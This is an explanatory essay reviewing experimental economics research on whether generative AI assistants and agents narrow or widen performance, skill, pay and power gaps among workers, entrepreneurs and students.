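# Does AI Assistance Narrow or Widen Gaps in Human Capability and Power?

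## What would it mean for AI to narrow or widen a gap?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material from instructions in ordinary language. People who use it at work usually get more done, or do it better, but some gain more than others. Since early 2023 economists have run experiments to find out whether it helps people who were already good at a job more than people who were struggling with it. AI narrows a gap when the weaker performers catch up, and widens it when the stronger ones pull further ahead.

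The word "gap" covers at least four things, and people who argue about AI and inequality often shift from one to another without saying so. The *output gap* is the difference between what two people produce on a task when both can use AI. The *skill gap* is the difference that would remain without AI. The *pay gap* is the difference in what they earn, which depends on their output and on how many other people can supply the same thing. The *power gap* is the difference in their ability to get their way over others without effective checks.

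AI can narrow a gap in output while widening a gap in power. Suppose AI lets every lawyer in a town draft contracts as well as the best lawyer used to, and one company supplies the software to all of them. The output gap among the lawyers almost disappears. But the company can now raise its price, favour some firms over others, or cut off a lawyer who sues it, and no lawyer has comparable power over the company.

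AI can also narrow a gap in output without eliminating the gap in skill, and there is some direct evidence of this. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina had to reply to a boss's email and attached report with a diagnosis of a business problem and a proposal. Randomly chosen participants could use an AI chat assistant. Without it, more educated people outscored less educated people by 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). With it, the lead was only 0.139. The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions. Among the people who had just used AI, the more educated led by 0.200. The second test was short and had its own scale, so this gap can't be compared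 directly with the earlier ones, but an education gap was still there when people worked without AI.

In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, Chen and Meng (2026) offer a theory of how more equal output affects pay. They argue that when AI brings everyone's work close to the same quality, buyers have less reason to pay extra for any particular person's skill. The money moves to assets AI does not supply, such as private data, computing power and distribution networks, and far fewer people own these than have skills. Pay could then become more unequal across the economy even as performance becomes more equal within each workplace. Chen and Meng do not predict whether total inequality will rise or fall. In their model, that depends on whether AI stays proprietary or becomes a cheap commodity, how concentrated ownership of those assets is, and how far firms share their profits with workers.

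### Assistants and agents

The gains at issue come from *AI augmentation*, in which a person uses AI to do more or better work while still directing that work. In automation, by contrast, a firm hands the task to software and needs no worker for it.

Augmentation comes in two forms, assistants and agents. An AI assistant suggests text, code or advice, which a person can accept, edit or ignore. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a typical example in a customer-support centre. The tool followed each chat with a customer and proposed replies, while the employee stayed responsible for the conversation. An AI agent is given a goal and carries out a chain of actions itself. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines agents in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some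 autonomy and use tools to reach specific goals.

Usage figures for Claude, the AI model of the company Anthropic, give a feel for the difference. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), someone who produces a blog post in the company's chat and Cowork products typically goes through 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the typical session that produces a blog post contains a single human instruction. A year earlier most use of Claude took the form of conversation, and long agentic tasks now make up a growing share. (Anthropic's statistics use "augmentation" in a narrower sense, for conversations in which the user learns, refines a piece of work or gets feedback. In January 2026 Anthropic put these at just over half of conversations on its chat site.)

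The workplace and online experiments in this section all tested assistants, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to agents. An agent might make a user's skill matter less, or it might leave the user with the parts of the task where people differ most, such as choosing the goal and noticing that the result is wrong.

### How an experiment finds who gains

Comparing workers who use AI with workers who don't is a poor way to measure AI's effect, because people choose whether to use it. Workers who are keen, well connected or desperate may sign up early, and they would have differed from their colleagues even without AI. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning access by lottery. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the access.

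A clear example is the experiment Noy and Zhang ran in early 2023, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks from their own line of work. Everyone did the first task without help. Half the participants then got access to the chatbot ChatGPT, while the other half had to register for an unrelated document editor so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Then everyone did the second task. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the first task without knowing who was in which group, and that grade served as the writer's *baseline performance*.

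To see who gained, a researcher sorts people into weak and strong starters by their first grade, then compares those with AI to those without it in each group. If the gain from AI is larger among the weak starters, AI narrowed the output gap.

A study of whether AI narrows a gap needs a group without AI, because people with unusually bad scores tend to improve anyway. A grade reflects both skill and luck, such as an awkward topic, a bad morning or a harsh marker. The people at the bottom of the first round had worse luck than average, and bad luck doesn't reliably repeat. In Noy and Zhang's control group, the correlation between first and second grades was 0.41, where 1 would mean that the first grade predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it gave no information. Someone who scored one standard deviation below average the first time would therefore score, on average, only about 0.41 below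 it the second time, a relative improvement of nearly 0.6 standard deviations without AI. If Noy and Zhang had studied only the people with ChatGPT, they would have credited that improvement to the software. With the control group, they could credit it with only the further drop in the correlation, to 0.14, among people who had access.

People who are randomly given access to a tool don't always use it. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, 80 percent of those with access used ChatGPT on the second task, as did between 10 and 20 percent of the control group. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the effect of being *offered* the tool, which economists call the intent-to-treat effect. The effect of *using* it is usually larger.

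Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, report both the effect of offering workers an AI tool and the effect of using it regularly. Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, arranged for 66 large firms to give half of 7,137 workers access to Copilot, its assistant for email, documents and meetings. The offer cut the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. For people who became regular users because of the offer, using Copilot in at least half the weeks, the cut was 3.6 hours. If the offer changed nothing for everyone else, dividing 1.3 by 3.6 gives the share of workers it turned into regular users, about 36 percent. Both are valid estimates of Copilot's effect, and in an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) guessed that the long-run effect would fall between them,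 since more people will take up the tool but latecomers may benefit less than the enthusiasts did.

Whether AI narrows or widens a gap can depend on how much each group uses it, as well as how much it helps them when they do. A tool might help weak performers most and still widen the output gap if strong performers use it far more. In the Argentine experiment, take-up was nearly even, at 81 percent among the less educated and 86 percent among the more educated. Cruces and colleagues warn that adoption in real workplaces may be uneven enough to weaken or reverse the levelling effect.

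### The same result can narrow one gap and widen another

Suppose one worker produces 10 units a day and another produces 20. With AI, the first produces 15 and the second produces 26. Has the gap narrowed?

The weaker worker's output rose 50 percent, from 10 units to 15, and the stronger worker's rose 30 percent, from 20 to 26. The *ratio gap*, the stronger worker's output divided by the weaker's, fell from 2.0 to 1.73. But the *absolute gap*, the difference between their outputs, rose from 10 units to 11. If each unit sells for $100, the stronger worker's daily lead grew from $1,000 to $1,100. A writer could therefore correctly report either that the gap narrowed or that it widened.

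| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Absolute gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| The example above | 15 | 26 | 11 | 1.73 |
| AI adds 5 units to each | 15 | 25 | 10 | 1.67 |
| AI adds 30 percent to each | 13 | 26 | 13 | 2.00 |

The third row is the central assumption in Chen and Meng's model. They reason that a novice and an expert who ask a chatbot for the same draft get much the same draft, so AI adds a fixed amount to everyone's output and the expert keeps an advantage only in editing. The spread between people then stays the same while the average rises, so any measure that divides the spread by the average falls. Chen and Meng use such a measure and conclude that AI evens out performance. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, use the difference in output between initially high and initially low producers as their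 main measure. By that measure, the same change does not narrow the gap.

Plain differences can also hide a change in who is ahead. If the weaker worker rose from 10 to 30 while the stronger one stayed at 20, the gap would still be 10 units, but the weaker worker would now lead. Benzell and Myers point out that a researcher who compares only the spread before and after, without following individuals, could miss such a swap.

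The Argentine result is a narrowing of the absolute gap. Cruces and colleagues measured everyone's gains in units of the spread of scores among less educated people without AI. The less educated gained 1.242 and the more educated gained 0.834. The researchers also checked whether the more educated gained less because the marking scale stopped at 10, leaving people near the top little room to rise. They found that scores with AI remained well spread out and had not bunched at the maximum. This concern applies to any study that uses grades, but much less to one that counts finished work.

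### What the experiments hold still

These experiments are all limited by their design, because everyone does the same task in the same job and nobody changes occupation, employer or price.

Guy Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* describes what this leaves out. AI may greatly speed up well-paid office work and barely affect lower-paid service work, which would widen the gap between occupations even if the gap between colleagues shrinks. Juniors and seniors in the same profession also do different work. At a law firm, a new associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients. The associate may well gain more from AI in an experiment that gives both of them the same memo, but the firm may decide that the same software lets it employ fewer associates. Lichtinger adds that AI could also work in the other direction by lowering the expertise an occupation demands, which would let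 more people into it and hold down the pay of those already there.

These studies also hold employers fixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed support staff at one company and its subcontractors, and had no data on wages, the firm's overall demand for labour or the kind of people it hired afterwards. Firms also tend to hire people with similar schooling for similar jobs, so a study inside one firm covers only a small part of the educational differences in a society. Cruces and colleagues recruited participants outside firms for this reason.

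Noy and Zhang's experiment leaves out changes in prices, which is easy to overlook. They paid participants a base fee of $10 plus a bonus of up to $14 that rose with the grades their work received. These rates stayed the same no matter how many good press releases the participants wrote. In a real market, a large increase in the supply of good press releases would probably lower the price of each one, and a writer who had doubled their output might earn no more than before.

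The tasks are also mostly simple and well specified. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found such tasks in over 70 percent of experimental studies. None of this makes the findings wrong, because keeping the job fixed lets researchers measure output reliably, but the findings cover only output.

### The older pattern

Before generative AI, economists had good reason to expect new office technology to favour people who were already ahead. Conventional computer programs follow explicit instructions, so computers took over work that people could spell out as rules, such as bookkeeping and data entry, which hurt wages in those jobs. At the same time, employers wanted more people who could program, analyse data or do research. Economists call this *skill-biased technological change*. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe two mechanisms: computers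 raised the productivity of highly educated workers most, and new equipment tended to require educated workers while replacing many less educated ones.

The pattern also appeared in manufacturing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier study of valve manufacturing, which found that firms that adopted information technology came to require more skill from their machine operators. Another study they cite found that industrial robots reduced employment most among blue-collar workers without a college education.

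So the early results on generative AI were surprising. In the customer-support centre, less skilled and less experienced staff resolved about 30 percent more problems per hour with the assistant, while the best staff's rate hardly changed.

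## When do weaker performers gain most?

The customer-support centre's records were detailed enough to suggest why its weaker and newer staff gained most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 3 million chats by 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the worker spent most of it diagnosing the problem. Half the chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access. Others covered rarer problems, such as how to deduct child support from an employee's wages.

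The company introduced the assistant over the autumn and winter of 2020 to 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. It ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Apart from a small pilot, access wasn't assigned at random. Two trainers from the software supplier taught everyone in small online sessions, and the contract capped the number of users, so people on the same team got the tool months apart. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each person's output changed when they got the tool with how output changed over the same months among people who didn't have it.

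This evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, because managers decided who got the tool first and seem to have favoured good workers. Before they had the tool, workers who eventually got it resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. A simple comparison puts the gain from AI at 24 percent, but this falls to 15 percent after adjusting for differences between individuals and time in the job. The figures of 14 percent overall and 34 percent for novices, which are also cited, come from the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The pilot did assign access at random, to about half of some 50 workers, and gave similar results. However, the researchers couldn't identify its control group, so they used everyone else without the tool as the comparison.

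The researchers ranked people's baseline performance on speed, the share of problems they resolved and customer satisfaction, and averaged the ranks over three months. With the assistant, the bottom fifth resolved 36 percent more problems an hour, or about half a problem more. The top fifth showed no significant change, so the output gap narrowed both as a difference and as a ratio. Time in the job had a separate effect. People in their first month gained 0.7 problems an hour, while people with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New hires with the assistant reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, compared with eight to ten months for new hires without it.

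Some of the difference between the top and bottom workers' gains may come from luck evening out, which the Noy and Zhang experiment needed a control group to exclude. But luck can't explain the whole result. If it did, the best workers' output should have dropped after they got the tool, as their good luck ran out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds.

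### Passing on the habits of the best workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. The supplier trained the model on past chats labelled by outcome, and gave extra weight to those by top performers. Much of what good support workers do is hard to write down as a rule. For example, they ask more questions before proposing a fix, which takes longer at first but saves time later. A model trained on their conversations can reproduce these habits and suggest them to new workers, but it has less to offer the best workers, who already have them.

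If this is right, weaker workers should start to write more like stronger ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar two sets of chats were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity between low-skill and high-skill workers was steady at 0.55 without AI and rose to 0.61 with it. This increase is larger than it looks, because even a single high-skill worker's chats from before and after the tool arrived had a similarity of only 0.67. Low-skill workers also changed their writing more than high-skill workers did. The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive", since the topics that customers raised may have changed too. Some of the increase may also come from workers accepting suggestions from the same software, which would make them sound more alike whether or not they had learned anything from the best workers.

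Software outages are a better test of whether people learned. On 10 September 2020 an engineer's test overloaded the system, and for some hours almost no chats had suggestions. The researchers measured how long chats took during several such outages. People who had been using the assistant still finished 15 to 25 percent faster than they had before they got it. They were little faster than before in an outage one month after adoption, but the improvement was clear after three months. It appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, not among those who mostly ignored them.

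This pattern fits the idea that workers learned from the software, but the estimates are unreliable. Outages were rare, the chats during them may have been unusual, and the researchers could measure only how long each chat took, not whether it solved the problem. The estimated speed-up during outages is larger than the 10 to 15 percent with the software running, which is hard to believe if the suggestions helped. Workers also chose how closely to follow the advice, and those who followed it may have been more eager to improve anyway.

 

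The most convincing evidence concerns rare problems. With the assistant, chats about the most common topics became about 10 percent shorter, and chats about moderately rare ones became 14 percent shorter. The reduction was only 11 percent for the rarest topics, because the model had seen few examples and sometimes offered nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then examined how often each worker had encountered a topic, holding the topic's overall frequency fixed. Chats became 15 percent shorter on the topics a worker knew least and 10 percent shorter on those they knew best. So the assistant helped most where its training covered more than the worker's own experience did, which is true of most of the job for a new or weak worker.

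The top fifth of workers resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's advice distracted them, or that they accepted an adequate reply instead of taking the time to write a better one. Over the following months, how often the best workers followed the advice rose as quickly as it did for everyone else. The supplier keeps training the model on their chats, so if they contribute less of their own, the model could eventually have less to pass on.

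### When the gap narrows from the top

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss among the best workers in a randomised experiment at Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. They studied 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job, who dealt with refunds, returns and shipping fees. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 of them had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, and the other 3,045 worked as before. Chats lasted a little under eight minutes on average, and workers usually handled two or three at once. At the start of each chat, the assistant offered a diagnosis and a proposed solution, which the worker could send with one click, edit or ignore. The assistant gave no help after this opening stage.

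The average effects were small. Workers with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 8.2 percent sooner, finished chats 1.1 percent faster and got ratings 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, normally 38 percent, didn't change. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules fix what support workers may offer a customer, and the assistant didn't add any options.

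The average is small because large changes in opposite directions largely offset each other. The table sorts workers with access into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the experiment.

| Baseline performance | Rating before | Rating with access | Estimated effect of access | Share of chats using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 | 39% |
| Second | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 | 25% |
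| Third | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 | 22% |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 (not significant) | 18% |
| Strongest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 | 18% |

By these estimates, access cut the gap between the strongest and weakest fifths by about 1.1 points, and roughly a quarter of that came from harm to the strongest. A manager who tracked only the gap would mistake this harm for improvement. Among customers of the strongest workers, the share giving one or two stars rose by 7 percentage points, and the share returning within three days rose by 0.9 points. Customers of the weakest workers were much happier but returned just as often. The gap narrowed in customer ratings, but there is little sign that weaker workers became better at solving customers' problems.

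The estimates probably overstate the movement at both ends. Only about 15 percent of chats get a rating, which left roughly 37 ratings per worker for sorting them into fifths. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a worker's average can easily be 0.3 points too high or too low by chance, and the top fifth will contain a disproportionate number of workers whose averages were too high. Comparing the top fifth with AI to the top fifth without it would remove the problem. But the regression behind these estimates adjusts for each worker's usual level and for the day, not separately for how control workers in each fifth changed. For the weakest fifth, the estimate is almost the same as the raw change in the table.

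The estimates for full use also look too large. They imply that workers in the weakest fifth would gain 2.1 points if they went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat. Their average rating would rise from 2.2 to 4.3, above the best workers' rating before the experiment, even though the tool helps only at the start of a chat.

Luck is less likely to explain the rise in returning customers, because Ni and colleagues sorted workers by ratings, not by how often their customers returned. The earlier support-centre study also found small quality losses among the best workers. Some harm to top performers is therefore plausible, even if 0.28 points is an overestimate.

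### Why the best workers did worse

Ni and colleagues attribute the harm to switching between customers. Message times show when a worker leaves one chat to write in another. Among the top fifth of workers, going from no use of the assistant to constant use raised the time spent away from each customer by about 24 percent; it did not rise in any other fifth. The top workers' replies also slowed by 15 to 17 percent in the middle and final stages of the chat, after the assistant's work was finished. More of their customers came back within ten minutes, as people do when a chat ends too soon, while later returns barely changed.

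On this account, good workers already had a rhythm for handling several conversations at once, and the assistant disrupted it. The evidence is only suggestive, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. Workers chose when to switch, and several estimates, including the 24 percent, meet only a loose standard of statistical significance.

The researchers also looked for other causes. The best workers don't appear to have had harder cases, since the mix of problems in each fifth stayed much the same. They don't appear to have had worse advice either, since the assistant's diagnosis matched the category the worker finally recorded about as often for them as for the weakest. Overreliance doesn't fit the evidence, because the best workers used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest did and were no less selective about which suggestions they took. Nor did they lose time checking advice they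 distrusted. They took 6.4 seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion, compared with 7.7 seconds for the weakest fifth, and their replies didn't slow down in the opening stage, where any checking would have happened.

If Ni and colleagues are right, the damage comes from how the tool fits into a job where workers serve several customers at once, and a worker who handled one chat at a time might avoid it.

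### A gap between people who would not share a job

The Argentine experiment, run between September and November 2025, was not limited to one employer's staff and used a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Cruces and colleagues counted people as less educated if they had finished secondary school but completed less than half of a further course. AI closed about three quarters of the education gap in task scores, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Less educated people with AI also scored far above more educated people without it.

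The problem concerned a cafeteria, a food-delivery service or an appliance shop, and the answer was in a report containing text, a chart and a table. Without AI, 50 percent of the less educated participants and 65 percent of the more educated found the root cause. With AI, 84 and 88 percent did. The researchers had loaded the report into the assistant beforehand, so participants could ask it for the answer. About two thirds of those who used it asked it to draft the whole reply, and 64 percent pasted its full text into the reply they submitted.

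The remaining gap seems to reflect how people used the assistant rather than how much, since the more and less educated groups sent it about the same number of messages, almost three on average. The more educated group gave it more detailed instructions and more often planned the conversation in steps. The less educated group was 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the assistant's whole answer.

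GPT-5-mini graded the replies and might have favoured prose written by another AI. To check for this, two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI or how educated anyone was. The correlation between their grades and the model's was above 0.9.

On the follow-up test without AI, more educated people outscored less educated people by 0.300 standard deviations among those who had never had the assistant, and by 0.200 among those who had just had access to it. Less educated people who'd been given access scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so the assistant did them no harm and may have taught them something. But the difference between the 0.300 and 0.200 gaps could easily be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether AI narrowed the skill gap at all.

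The test was also easy for anyone who had paid attention. It came straight after the task and asked about the same business problem, so a person could do well by remembering the assistant's diagnosis. Among people who got a lot of help, those who spent longer than the median time on the task scored 0.732 on the later test, and those who spent less scored 0.065, although the two groups had done about equally well on the main task with AI. Cruces and colleagues did not assign anyone to work slowly, and people who take their time may differ in other ways.

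### Writers, consultants and programmers

Early experiments in other professions, using models that are now several generations old, also mostly found that AI narrowed gaps. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, access to ChatGPT narrowed the gap in grades, cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, the study included 758 consultants, and those with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster on tasks that suited the model. Quality rose by about 43 percent among consultants with below-average baseline performance and by 17 percent among those in the upper half. The gap therefore narrowed in proportional terms. It also narrowed in absolute terms, unless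 the stronger half's initial scores were more than two and a half times those of the weaker half.

The evidence on programmers is noisier. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues, combines trials of GitHub Copilot with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a third large company. At the time, Copilot suggested completions for code as a developer typed. Developers with access completed 26 percent more tasks, but the margin of error is wide, from about 6 to 46 percent. Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* reports gains of 27 to 39 percent for recent hires and junior developers and 8 to 13 percent for senior ones. Part of that difference arises because junior developers took up the tool more readily. The researchers did not see the code, so they couldn't judge the quality of the extra work.

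### Advice that people can use as it comes

The jobs in these studies differ, but their tasks share two features that favour weaker performers. First, each task is bounded. A worker has one customer's problem to resolve, one press release to write or one email to answer, and somebody else has already decided that it is worth doing. Second, good answers are known, or at least easy to recognise. The support-software supplier could label old chats by whether they had ended well, Alibaba had written procedures for each kind of complaint, and the researchers had built a root cause into the Argentine problem.

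People could also use the advice almost unchanged, by clicking once at Taobao or pasting it into the reply in Argentina. This matters most, because someone who copies an answer gets a result as good as that answer, whatever their own ability. Suppose the assistant's answer is worth 7 out of 10. Someone who would have scored 4 alone gains 3 points by using it, while someone who would have scored 8 loses a point if they use it to save time. In this simple case, the weakest performers gain a lot, those near the top see little change and the very best do somewhat worse, much as in the support centre. This pattern fits programming less well, because developers have to make each suggestion work with the rest of the code.

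The same reasoning applies to older kinds of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of an AI that suggested routes where taxi drivers were likely to find passengers. Drivers could follow a route without knowing why it was a good one. The suggestions cut drivers' search time by 5 percent, and the least experienced drivers benefited most.

These gains depend on the AI's answers being worth using. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave their consultants a business case designed to fall outside GPT-4's abilities, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The advice was as fluent as before, and nothing in its wording showed that it was wrong. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) counts users' expertise and ability to evaluate the AI's output among the conditions for any gain. Stronger performers tend to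 have more of both, and when entrepreneurs in Kenya got AI advice on running their businesses, it was the stronger ones who gained.

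## When do stronger performers gain most?

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, recruited in 2023 through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their task was more open-ended than fixing a single fault for a customer, because each had to work out what was wrong, what to ask the AI and which of its suggestions to act on.

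The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to get a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one. The other 318 owners got business guides written for small firms in developing countries. The guides served as a placebo, since such guides rarely change anything and only one participant ever mentioned them. The researchers surveyed everyone about revenue and profit three times before the experiment and four times in the two months or so after it began, then combined the answers into one index.

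On average, the assistant made no detectable difference, with an estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations and a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.16. But the effects were very different for owners whose baseline performance was above and below the median, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. The *Management Science* version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the weaker half did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, while the stronger half "may have benefited by over 15%". If both estimates are right, AI widened the gap in business performance in both absolute and relative terms. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because each half had its own control group.

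The loss among weaker owners is better established than the gain among stronger ones. In the 2024 paper, the effect on the weaker half was −0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.15 to −0.03. The effect on the stronger half was 0.19, but its margin of error ran from −0.02 to 0.38, which includes zero. A few very successful businesses make that half's results noisy. If the assistant had no effect on stronger owners, chance would still produce a result this large about 7 percent of the time, or 9 percent after Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects at once. The difference between the two halves is better established, with a corrected figure of 2 percent. The summary published with *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), a later article for managers, gives the 15 percent gain without the uncertainty around it.

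### What owners did with the advice

Weaker and stronger owners used the assistant in much the same way. The median user sent nine messages in the weaker half and eight in the stronger half, and received 15 suggestions in both. The two halves asked about similar topics. Otis and colleagues also trained a program to predict from an owner's questions which half the owner belonged to. It was right 49 percent of the time, worse than the 52 percent it would have scored by always picking the larger group. It did no better when it used the assistant's answers.

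With the assistant, weaker and stronger owners changed their businesses in different ways. When the later surveys asked about recent changes, 41 percent of weaker owners without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the assistant used more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests that their changes were more specific to their businesses. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. About 11 percent of stronger owners with access mentioned the assistant unprompted, compared with 2 or 3 percent of weaker ones.

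Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at selecting advice that suited their business and putting it into practice. Suppose the assistant offers five suggestions, of which two would raise profit by 10 percent and three would cut it by 5 percent. An owner who recognises a good suggestion gains 10 percent, while one who picks at random gains 1 percent on average. An owner drawn to the bad ideas, perhaps because they sound familiar, loses 5 percent. In the Argentine experiment, a person could paste in the assistant's answer and do about as well as the assistant, but the Kenyan owners had to judge for themselves which suggestions were good.

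This explanation is less certain than the result it explains. Otis and colleagues analysed the texts to understand a surprising finding, and their account changed. In a February 2024 draft, they attributed the weaker owners' losses to asking for help with harder problems. Discounts and advertising also can't be harmful in general, since among owners without AI, 55 percent of the stronger half mentioned them, compared with 41 percent of the weaker half. A price cut might bring one shop enough new customers to pay for itself but lose money for another, and the surveys don't show which cuts had which effect.

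The losses occurred even though the researchers warned everyone with access that the assistant might give wrong or unhelpful advice, and urged them to think carefully about what to implement. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice. But coaches would cost much more than the assistant, which Holtz puts at a few dollars per participant once built.

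### A disowned study of scientists

For about six months, another paper seemed to show the same pattern among highly trained professionals. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described an AI tool that proposed new materials to more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company. It reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, because they could tell which proposals were worth testing, while the bottom third gained little. Leading economists praised the work, and it became a standard example of AI widening gaps.

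In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. The paper is therefore not evidence that AI favours top scientists. It also doesn't support the Kenyan explanation, although both give very similar accounts of who gains and why. Research reviews written before then may still rely on the paper.

### Skill with AI or knowledge of the subject

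Stronger owners might have chosen better because they knew more about business, or because they were better at working with a chatbot. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tried to separate these two abilities. They asked 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how large language models work. The students had to study for at least three hours a day for three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the rest could use anything except language models. Everyone then took a 28-question multiple-choice exam and could bring one page of notes.

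Students with ChatGPT averaged 56 percent, compared with 48 percent for those without it. Neither students with better grades nor those who already knew more about the subject gained detectably more from ChatGPT. The students who gained most were good at working with AI, which Anand and Idan define as asking precise questions, checking the answers and refining the request. Among beginners, ChatGPT helped those with this skill a lot and those without it much less.

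The finding is hard to rely on, because the paper is inconsistent about how the researchers measured skill with AI. It lists the skill among the things students rated in themselves before the study, but later states that the researchers inferred it from behaviour rather than asking students to rate it. If they judged it from how students worked with ChatGPT during the study, good learners would tend to look like good users, and the link between skill and gains would be partly circular. The exam measured what students had learned, whereas the Kenyan experiment measured how well people did with the assistant available. The sample of 179 students, 29 of whom dropped out, is also too small to show that grades make no difference.

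Anand and Idan also gave some beginners with ChatGPT a map of the main topics and a suggested order for studying them. These beginners averaged 45 percent on the exam, compared with 38 percent for beginners who had ChatGPT alone, and the standard deviation of their scores was 14 percentage points instead of 22. The map seemed to help most where skill with AI was low. Another group of beginners had to study for an extra hour a day and did no better. The map's benefits are tentative, because the groups were small and the difference in average scores isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. But they make sense if a large part of open-ended work is knowing what to ask next, because being given a plan makes the task more like those in which weaker performers gain most.

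### Directing an agent

The Kenyan owners seem to have differed mainly in judgement, which is also most of what people contribute when they use an AI agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change.

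An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating measures *domain expertise*, or command of the problem at hand. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must apply when it reconciles accounts. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

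The model also judged whether each user had achieved their goal. Anthropic calls a session a *verified success* if the model judged it successful and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
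| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the benefit comes from moving from novice to intermediate, which raises the verified success rate by at least 13 percentage points. Moving from intermediate to expert adds only about 5 more. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software, so they don't simply reflect experts choosing easier or different jobs.

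Experts also got more work from the agent per instruction and recovered more often when a session went wrong. An expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and about 600 words for a novice's. When a session ran into errors or failed tests, experts reached verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. Novices abandoned 19 percent of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 percent. The difference in ability to recover may be larger than these figures suggest, because experts' troubled sessions involved more valuable, and probably harder, problems.

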